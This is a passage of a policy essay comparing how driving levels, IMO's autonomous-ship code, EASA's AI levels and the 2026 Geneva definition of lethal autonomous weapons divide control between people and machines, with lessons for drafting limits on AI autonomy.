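The DMV did challenge Tesla's advertising. Tesla's website had described a system designed to complete trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension.

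Tesla had two ways to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). It could stop using the name Autopilot or confirm that its cars could operate without active human monitoring. Confirming this would have justified the name but contradicted what Tesla had told the DMV about Level 2.

In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It is still asking a court to overturn the DMV's finding, and argues in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV wrongly labelled it a false advertiser. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* describes the complaint.

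Customers have also sued Tesla, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that California buyers could not sue as a class because they had not all seen the same statements. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the court did not decide whether the advertising was false, and the case continues.

Tesla now calls its Full Self-Driving software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Germany's transport ministry had objected that the old name was misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Germany is now backing Tesla's application for approval across the EU. In the United States, Tesla still sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

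Advertising law can force a company to describe its product to customers the same way it does to regulators. This would help if a seller of AI agents assured a regulator that a person approves every action but told customers that nobody needs to. But renaming a product doesn't change what the software does or how closely anyone watches it.

### Germany and the driver who looks away

Germany wrote the division of work between human and system into its road traffic act. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes the two main steps. A 2017 amendment legalised Level 3 driving, and a 2021 amendment allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas.

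Under the 2017 rules, a driver using a Level 3 system may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must remain alert enough to take over. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, even while the car steers itself, according to the statutory text in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*. Drivers using only assistance systems may not turn away, and a Bundestag paper on the amendment explains that doing so can count as negligence.

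The law also requires the car to record when the system is active, to help investigators after an accident. A prohibition on AI autonomy would need a similar requirement, since investigators couldn't otherwise tell whether a person or a machine was in charge.

The German act calls its Level 3 systems "highly or fully automated", although "high driving automation" is SAE's name for Level 4 and "full driving automation" its name for Level 5. The drafters in 2017 had relied on a separate German scale. Early in 2026, the government proposed replacing the phrase with "automated driving". Two countries could similarly sign a treaty against "fully automated" systems while using the term for quite different machines.

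For Level 4, the 2021 amendment limits each vehicle to an approved area of public road, so permission depends on the operational design domain as well as the level. It also requires a technical supervisor who can remotely deactivate the vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres, so a Level 4 car can still be under some human control. Manufacturers can so far obtain EU type approval for Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500.

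UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, applies the Level 3 idea internationally. SAE says only that the driver should get sufficient time to respond to a request to take over. Under the UN regulation, a car whose driver doesn't respond must ordinarily wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins its emergency stopping procedure. A clause that permitted vetoes could also set a minimum time, but the ten-second rule for motorways can't show how long an officer needs to assess a target.

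Level 3 systems have not sold well. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained German approval for theirs, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand. Taking over from a Level 3 system is also difficult for the driver. In the experiments on automation failures, people recovered less well when a machine had been making the choices, and a Level 3 driver may have to recover within seconds after reading email for half an hour.

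### Britain's legal test and China's standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving vehicles without using SAE levels. A vehicle counts as self-driving if its maker designed it to travel autonomously using a particular feature and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

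The maker's intention is still half of the test, but before authorising a vehicle, the government must also be satisfied that it can do what the maker intends. The Act also requires safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that SAE's levels do not contain.

The Act grew out of a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The commissions used the SAE levels to aid discussion, but wanted a clear legal line between helping a driver and replacing one. One reason was that people are bad at passively monitoring a machine, so the law should not hold anyone responsible for watching a car that supposedly drives itself. They also thought the person in the driving seat should only have to respond to a clear demand from the car. SAE also expects a Level 3 user to notice obvious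 failures, such as a broken suspension, when the car gives no warning.

China has its own six-level standard, GB/T 40429-2021, which closely resembles SAE's. Its Level 0, however, includes emergency assistance, such as automatic braking, which SAE leaves out of its scale. A car's level does not by itself permit it to use the road. When China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, it restricted both to designated roads, one in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

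The British approach is harder to evade than California's permit threshold, because a company can't escape the test just by assigning its vehicle a lower SAE level. But it depends on a regulator with the expertise to judge the vehicle and the power to demand evidence. A national AI law could create such a regulator, but a treaty between rival states probably could not, so its drafters might have to settle for a cruder test that outsiders can check.

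### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in limited areas, which puts them at Level 4. According to Waymo's own analyses, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Tesla claims on its German website that its supervised software is "7x safer" than human drivers, which Lambert notes is measured against an estimated US average. Waymo also claims large safety gains, but for a Level 4 service, while Tesla's product is Level 2. The companies' figures aren't comparable, because each company produced its own, they use different baselines, and Tesla's includes the work of a human driver who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The figures also don't show that danger rises with the level of automation.

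A low level of automation does not prevent serious harm either. In October 2026, Lambert reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla had crossed a highway median and killed a man, and that Tesla's own data showed its driver assistance was engaged at the time. One crash can't establish a rate, or even that the software was at fault, but having a driver responsible for the car did not prevent it.

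Waymo has had problems that are not apparent from its overall record. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, where a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that the construction-site incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

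The crash figures and the ban are compatible. A car can have very few injury crashes over millions of miles, many of them on city streets, and still be unable to recognise a closed freeway lane. Injury statistics also exclude near misses, which a regulator may reasonably act on before anyone gets hurt, particularly when road workers are standing in the lane.

The DMV dealt with the hazard by restricting where the cars could drive. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. The company then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. On city streets, the cars still operated at Level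 4 with nobody at the wheel.

A rule based only on levels would have had to allow Waymo's cars on both kinds of road or ban them from both, even though the DMV had found a specific danger on only one. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Lifting it would not require any change in the cars' automation level.

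## Degrees of autonomy for ships and levels of AI for aircraft

A cargo ship passes through harbours, busy shipping lanes and open sea on a single trip, and the division of work between people and software may change at each stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, began its work on autonomous ships with four degrees of autonomy. In May 2026 it adopted a safety code for these ships that doesn't use them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has kept numbered levels for AI and attaches safety duties to them.

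### Four degrees for reviewing old treaties

Most shipping treaties assume that a ship has a crew. Between 2018 and 2021, IMO's members went through the existing treaties to find out which provisions would cause trouble for ships with few people aboard, or none. They used four degrees of autonomy:

1. The ship has automated processes and decision support. Seafarers aboard operate it and are ready to take control, although some operations may run unsupervised at times.
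2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers aboard who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers aboard.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The reviewers asked whether each provision would prevent a ship at a given degree from operating, apply without difficulty, need amendment or clarification, or not apply at all. For instance, a ship at degree one can easily follow a rule that somebody on the bridge must keep watch, but a ship at degree three cannot follow it literally.

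IMO said at the time that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. Moving from degree two to three removes the crew, and moving from three to four replaces a human decision-maker with software. Degree four doesn't specify whether anyone is aboard. The degree number therefore combines whether the ship has a crew aboard with who makes the decisions, much as a driving level combines who drives with where the car can drive.

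None of this did much harm in a review of treaties, because the reviewers could consider each provision at all four degrees and never had to decide which degree a particular ship belonged to. When they finished in 2021, IMO favoured a new code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy".

### A code without degrees

The code IMO adopted five years later is an annex to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It defines a maritime autonomous surface ship as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", but it describes modes of operation rather than numbered degrees. A mode specifies whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is aboard. Owners have to describe the modes for each function and each phase of the voyage, including who or what performs the function, who supervises it, and where they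 are.

The committee's account of the adoption, in the main part of IMO's report, does not explain why the code leaves out the degrees. The code's principles suggest a reason, since they call for rules "at the functional level", and a single degree for a whole ship would not fit such rules. The older vocabulary still appears in debate. One state suggested that strict liability might be appropriate for ships with "higher levels of autonomy", but the code has no scale for deciding which ships those are.

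IMO also defines "autonomous" by function. The term covers processes or equipment designed and verified to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. These control actions are almost exactly the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Under this definition, software that only analyses radar signals could count as autonomous even if a person makes every steering decision. A treaty that used IMO's definition to ban "autonomous" systems would therefore ban far more than its drafters probably intended.

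The code splits navigation into four functions: planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of them can be autonomous while the others are not. The master, the person in command of the ship, must approve the voyage plan and any change to it before the navigation system uses it. Avoiding a collision needs no such approval, but people must be able to override the system immediately, through simple controls that are independent of it. This division is sensible because the master has time to review a voyage plan but may not have time to approve a manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

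IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* explains that the code applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory. It excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. IMO plans to gather experience with the code, adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group ran out of time to discuss how to gather the experience, so the committee postponed the question to its December 2026 session.

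### One voyage from harbour to harbour

A hypothetical cargo ship with nobody aboard makes a 20-hour voyage. An operator ashore steers it out of the first harbour, software navigates across the open sea, and the operator then steers it into the second harbour. Software runs the engines throughout, but only the operator can release the gas that puts out an engine-room fire.

IMO's model certificate has a grid for recording arrangements like this. The simplified version below shows in brackets the old degree that would best describe each entry.

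| Function | Leaving harbour (2 hours) | Open sea (16 hours) | Entering harbour (2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | Operator ashore (3) | Software (4) | Operator ashore (3) |
| Running the engines | Software (4) | Software (4) | Software (4) |
| Releasing fire-fighting gas | Operator ashore (3) | Operator ashore (3) | Operator ashore (3) |

Suppose a port bans ships at degree four, and each ship is classed by the degree it uses for most of its voyage. The port would have to turn away a ship classed at degree four even if a person would steer it through the harbour. Giving each phase of the voyage its own degree doesn't solve the problem, because software would still run the engines while the person steers. The port is presumably concerned about collisions, so it could specify a function and a place instead of a degree, and ban ships from using software to avoid collisions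 inside the harbour limits unless a person is steering.

If two engineers who can take control join the ship, collision avoidance in the harbours moves from degree three to degree two, although the same operator ashore is doing the same job with the same equipment. At sea it stays at degree four. Under the code, the engineers' presence instead means that the master should also be aboard, to keep people safe. IMO could attach that duty directly to the presence of people because it no longer had to fit their presence into a scale of autonomy.

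The radio link to shore may also fail while the ship is leaving harbour. The code calls for connections that survive any single failure. If the link is lost anyway, the ship should, when necessary, enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as stopping and holding its position. Software would then be controlling the ship where the port wanted a person in control. A strict ban on degree four would make the ship unlawful while it was doing the safest thing available. A ban on autonomous weapons would face a similar problem when an enemy jams the link, and its drafters would have to specify what the weapon may still do. The equivalent of stopping the ship would usually be breaking off the attack.

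When a ship returns to remote control, its operators should, under the code, have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume responsibility. If an operator needs 15 minutes and the ship is travelling at 12 knots, the handover has to begin at least three nautical miles before the harbour limits. The code also calls for a clear indication, ashore and on the ship, of where control lies, and for arrangements that prevent two places from controlling the ship at once. The user of an AI agent can change its level without any such preparation.

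### A responsible person in every mode

The code calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master may work ashore if nobody is aboard. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. Crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions.

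This comes close to a prohibition on ships without human control, and IMO wrote it without having to measure how autonomous a ship is. In its 2021 plan, IMO had promised a code suitable for degree four, but the adopted code allows software to navigate only if a person is in charge.

The code is much less clear about how closely the master has to watch. It sets no minimum time for a handover and no maximum number of ships per operator. If a control centre approved for one ship adds a second, though, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. "Ample time" can mean whatever the approving authority accepts. A master who is nominally responsible for a ship at three in the morning may be no more useful than the sleeping computer user with a veto, although the code does call for enough rest and for watch duties that keep people attentive.

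The approving authority is normally the government of the state whose flag the ship flies, or an organisation acting for it. The owner proposes the modes of operation, and the authority reviews the risk assessment, test results and division of tasks before it issues a certificate. Surveyors then inspect the ship every year and should survey it again after major changes, which can include software updates that affect the system's compatibility, security or stability. A shipowner therefore can't decide the approved modes just by stating its intent, as a carmaker can when assigning a driving level.

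Ships should also keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their operations and automated decisions, and the records should be available to investigators on request. This arrangement works only where a regulator can demand evidence, as does Britain's test for self-driving vehicles, and a rival navy would not allow that.

### The European levels for aircraft

EASA grades AI by how the human user and the system share decisions, and by how much authority the user keeps. Guidance that it published in March 2024 divides three levels into two parts each:

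| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: assistance | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the user to make decisions | Full |
| 2A: human-machine teaming | Carries out tasks under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B: human-machine teaming | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in when alerted | Limited |
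| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A camera system that helps aircraft land could be at several of these levels. It is at 1A if it outlines the runway on the pilot's display, at 1B if it recommends abandoning a landing because a vehicle is on the runway, and at 2B if it can abandon the landing itself while the pilot supervises.

Under the guidance, the company seeking approval must classify its system and justify the level it chose. At every level, the company must also show, among other things, that its training data suit the system's operating conditions and that the model performs reliably in them.

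Other duties increase with the level, particularly those concerning the pilot. For a 1A system, existing rules on cockpit displays cover much of what is needed. A 1B system should also explain its output to the user in a way that is useful during the flight. At Level 2, designers have to work out how the person and the system divide tasks, communicate and recover from each other's mistakes. A 2B system also has to support a shared understanding of the situation, because either the person or the system may need to adjust the plan.

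The level and the seriousness of a possible failure together determine how demanding the duties are. A 1A display that puts the runway in the wrong place could contribute to a crash, while a 2A system that tunes the radio to the wrong frequency will usually cause only a nuisance. If the duties depended on the level alone, the radio system would be treated more strictly than the display.

The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. It doesn't forbid Level 3, but a company that wanted to fly such a system would have no agreed method of showing that it was safe. Since aircraft systems need approval before they can fly, the gap is a serious obstacle in practice. A treaty that left out its top level would instead leave states free to use systems at that level, because states may generally do whatever they have not agreed to give up.

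### Sorting rules and scaling duties

IMO used its degrees to ask how a rule would apply if a ship had no crew or made its own decisions. One ship could fall under several degrees, because the result was a list of treaty provisions that needed work. EASA has to assign a level to an actual product, because the company's duties depend on that level. Mistakes matter more there, but engineers and officials can discuss a doubtful case before the aircraft flies, and the severity of a possible failure gives them another reason to demand more evidence.

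A prohibition would need to give a definite answer for each system, as EASA does. A ship's degree of autonomy can change during a voyage, which suggests that drafters should name the phase of the operation as well as the function and the human role. For example, a clause could forbid software to choose a target during an attack unless a person has approved that target, but allow the same software to navigate to the area.

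## Sharkey's five levels of weapons control and the text agreed in Geneva in 2026

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, drew up a set of levels for weapons and marked the ones he thought states should not accept. This brings his scheme closer to a prohibition than the scales for cars, ships and aircraft. He brought it to the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva in 2018. In 2026, governments there agreed on a description of autonomous weapons that refers to functions and contains no levels.

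### Five levels, three of them unacceptable

Sharkey developed his analysis in a book chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016). He condensed it for diplomats in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which he wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. He adapted the levels from research on supervisory control, Sheridan and Verplank's field. The last column below shows the closest match on their scale.

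| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | 1 |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | 2–3 |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable | 5 |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable | 6 |
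| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | 7–10 |

Sharkey merged the top four levels of the older scale. He put his threshold below the line between approval and veto, so he would forbid both weapons that need a person's approval to attack and weapons that attack unless a person vetoes it.

His reasons come from psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slower, deliberate one, and stress or time pressure easily disrupts the slower one. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions for others, tend to believe whatever they are told, and don't consider what evidence is missing. Someone who sees men loading rakes onto a truck may conclude they are loading rifles. A man firing a gun looks like a fighter until somebody checks and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

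At level 3, the computer presents one answer and the person tends to accept it, which researchers call automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. At level 4, the person has only a short time to veto an attack, which makes the bias worse. The attack goes ahead if the person does nothing, and Sharkey thinks this undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. His example of a rushed veto is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

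One experiment and one set of accidents are too little evidence to estimate how often approval fails. But Sharkey's threshold is consistent with the pooled experiments on automation, in which people recovered worst from failures once the machine began choosing the action.

However, the line between levels 2 and 3 would be hard to defend in a treaty. A designer could turn a level 3 system into a level 2 system by having it list two implausible targets alongside the one it proposes. Sharkey saw part of this problem and warned that people may simply take the top item on a ranked list. Under his scheme, approving a single proposed target is unacceptable even if an officer spends two hours checking it first, while picking quickly from a list of three could be acceptable.

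Sharkey's list of conditions for meaningful human control is more useful than his numbered levels. The commander should understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack, notice changes since the planning stage, take an active part, have time to weigh the target's importance and the likely harm to civilians, and be able to call off the attack quickly. An inspector could test some of these conditions, such as the time available, without assigning a level.

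A treaty with Sharkey's threshold would also outlaw equipment that many navies already rely on. The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles and has been in service since 1980, would be at level 5. It searches for, tracks and fires at threats without an operator's input during the engagement, and more than twenty other states have adopted it, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

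Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept Sharkey's levels, with slight changes, but dropped the single threshold. They proposed "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and how the weapon works determine the level of control the law requires for each use. Such rules could require only a human veto when a warship at sea defends itself against incoming missiles, and full deliberation before a strike in a town. This approach would suit weapons better than one threshold for every situation, but states would have to agree on many rules, and then on which rule applied to a given attack.

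### The wording of paragraph 25

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts chaired by a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group worked from his "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on.

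The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 now covers a combination of weapons and technology "operating together, that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Like the US military's definition, the paragraph sets one boundary for named functions.

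Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, considers the paragraph a mixed success. He examines its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put on record how the group had understood the words "capable of." According to the United Nations transcript, they govern everything that follows, and neither the purpose of a system's design nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. A weapons maker therefore can't avoid the definition by declaring a modest intention, although a carmaker can choose a lower driving level that way.

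But a test of capability does not take into account how people use the weapon. The missile battery with an approval mode and a veto mode would fall under paragraph 25 even if its crew never switched to veto mode. This is tolerable in the Geneva text, which mostly attaches duties such as testing and training to these weapons and forbids only some of them. A ban on use that copied the paragraph would forbid the battery even while an officer was carefully approving each launch.

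The chair also explained that a system counts if it can kill, even when its operators use it only to destroy a building. Belgium had worried that a reference to lethal force would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. The adopted wording does seem to leave out systems that can't kill.

**"Operating together"** replaced "functionally integrated", which delegations understood in different ways. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari disagrees. The old phrase covered only components that a weapon needs in order to work. It excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without the data. The new phrase could include much looser arrangements, such as a network in which one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and the closest launcher fires. The combination may change from one attack to the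 next, so it may be impossible to say in advance what belongs to the weapon.

The words "capable of" broaden this further, since a component may count merely because it could contribute to an attack. Sari points out that states might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. On this reading, a general-purpose model that sorts drone footage at headquarters could become part of an autonomous weapon when its output feeds one. This would be a serious defect in a ban, which could then cover much of an army's software.

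A weapon that needs a person's approval cannot engage without "intervention", but one that a person can only veto can. On a plain reading, paragraph 25 therefore separates approval from veto, though it mentions neither. This puts Sharkey's levels 4 and 5 inside the definition and his level 3 outside it unless the weapon can also operate at a higher level.

The paragraph sets no standard for the intervention, so a reflexive click appears to count as much as a considered decision. The 2025 draft included a request that states reduce automation bias, but only for weapons inside the definition. Sharkey rejected level 3 mainly because an officer might approve a computer's target without much thought, and a weapon used that way would fall outside the definition.

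### What it means to select a target

Delegates argued for two years about whether to include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". They dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari complains that delegates never settled what selecting a target involves.

Armed forces select targets in stages. In NATO's procedure, political guidance limits the kinds of target, staff then find and study possible targets, lawyers and commanders check them, and the people carrying out the attack confirm that they have the right target. Even with an autonomous weapon, people do some of this work before launch.

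The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars, can be sent into an area without anyone knowing where a radar is. It circles, compares the signals it detects with a stored library, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be, but the Harpy finds the particular radar. Sharkey's scheme would put it at level 5, which doesn't reflect the work people have done.

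Sari would therefore define these weapons as systems that select and engage, with "select" understood to include identification. Listing "identify", "select" and "engage" separately suggests that a person or a machine performs each function entirely, and a state could try to escape the definition by giving a person a token part in one function. The group kept all three verbs.

Sari also connects selection to the duty in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. He divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the thing about to be hit is that target. An officer can decide before a weapon is launched that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but can't yet know whether an object that a sensor later detects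 is a launcher or a civilian vehicle.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must not delegate these legal judgments to a machine. Since an autonomous weapon acts alone after activation, its users must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari replies that the last part of verification can't happen until the weapon has found a possible target. If only people may do that part, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

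Sari is right that somebody or something has to check the object after the launch. But the ICRC's position is more workable than he suggests if users set tight limits on where and for how long the weapon searches. If a Harpy searches an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes, its users can be fairly sure in advance that any radar it matches will be a warship's. They would be much less sure if it searched a port for a week. Their confidence therefore depends heavily on these limits, which neither Sharkey's levels nor the definition in paragraph 25 contains.

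### Targets that a person has already chosen

Paragraph 25 has an exception for weapons launched at a target that a person has already picked, such as a missile that steers itself to a particular tank. The exception also covers a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a grouping that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. If the attackers specify only a category of target and the weapon selects which members to attack, the definition applies.

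Delegates discussed what the exception would cover during the last week of talks, according to transcripts in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", because a person would then have to determine each member. In the transcript of 1 September, Norway understood the exception to cover a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, but not three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield or "enemy vehicles" in general.

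Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan feared a loophole. An officer's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels. If a convoy moves at 40 km/h and the weapon arrives half an hour after the assessment, the convoy could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its original position, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The weapon then has to find it again, possibly among similar vehicles.

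One proposed remedy was to apply the exception only if the person had also determined the moment of the attack. Israel objected that the essential human judgment is the choice of target. China pointed out that since the First World War armies have used weapons that the target sets off, and that their operators can't know the exact moment in advance. The change would have extended the definition to many weapons that nobody calls autonomous. Singapore suggested taking the "anticipated circumstances" into account, since nobody can determine what the weather or the enemy will do. When the chair recorded the group's understanding of the exception on 4 September, he mentioned who had determined the group of targets, but not time or circumstances.

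### Whether the experts considered levels

Sharkey's paper presented a level scheme to the Geneva experts in 2018, but the record contains no explanation of why the 2026 text has none. The chair named design purpose and primary function, but not levels of autonomy, when he listed the alternatives the group had rejected for paragraph 25. He also doesn't mention levels of autonomy in his later account of the three years of work.

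One clue is that the United States had already warned that a definition based on levels might become obsolete. The chair said in September 2026 that the group wanted a description that would "withstand the test of time", and Nigeria, an observer, praised the definition as functional and technologically neutral. Another clue is that the talks had concentrated on functions well before the final session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two papers by the chair on the weapons' "critical functions".

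Politics may also have mattered. Sharkey judged whether his levels were acceptable, and states that own a Phalanx were unlikely to adopt a scale that classed it as unacceptable. Paragraph 25 probably covers the Phalanx too, but the only consequence is a set of duties that its owners may think they already meet. This explanation fits the positions that states took, although no delegation gave it as a reason.

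### What happened to the limits in the draft

The December 2025 text went well beyond a definition by asking states to restrict what types of target the weapon can attack, where and for how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make on its own.

These restrictions can reduce mistaken attacks without changing a weapon's level on Sharkey's scale. Suppose a level 5 weapon searches for military trucks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. The expected number of false matches is 0.05 if it scans 50 civilian vehicles on a remote road, and 5 if it scans 5,000 in a city. Shorter missions and smaller areas reduce the number of vehicles it scans, and a limit of two attacks prevents it from acting on more than two mistakes.

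The public statements leave some doubt about how much of this remained in the adopted report. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control. After the adoption, Panama regretted that the report lacked some practical guidance on how to apply them, while Italy said that the report did contain concrete measures. Neither country mentioned the four limits individually.

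A clearer loss is the restriction of the weapons to military objects, which was in the 2025 draft but had been removed by the time of the ICRC's August paper. The ICRC wanted it restored in a form that allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again when the weapon arrives.

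Under the draft, states were also not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, and that "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

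A fourth provision may have disappeared in the final hours. The 2025 draft said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. On 4 September, shortly before the last negotiating session, Turkey was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, France listed limits on a system's changes to its mission among the elements missing from the report. Austria complained at the same meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not identify them.

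The 2025 draft required "human judgement and control", but in September the chair, Turkey and the United States all used a slightly different phrase, "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" clearly describes only the judgment, so a state could argue that software may provide the control.

### Six positions and a refused word

Delegations praised the same report but disagreed about its purpose. Russia told the United Nations preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. A threshold based on any scheme of levels would conflict with that position because it would take the decision away from individual states.

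Turkey was ready to accept the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations. It read "must" as a reminder of duties each state already has, and denied that the text requires constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The United States called the definition flexible and clear. It wanted the experts to keep working for several years on how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. China, which has its own narrower definition, welcomed the report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

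Austria thought the result fell well short of what was needed. It argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing and that states should use the agreed elements to negotiate a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". The ICRC also wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. It proposed forbidding autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present, coming close or touching them, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. It doubts that anyone could use such weapons in realistic combat conditions without a significant risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

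This proposed ban depends on what the weapon attacks, and an inspector could partly check it by examining the target profiles. It would also cover simple weapons that would rank low on a scale of machine sophistication. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations, even though it did not reflect all the progress made in the talks.

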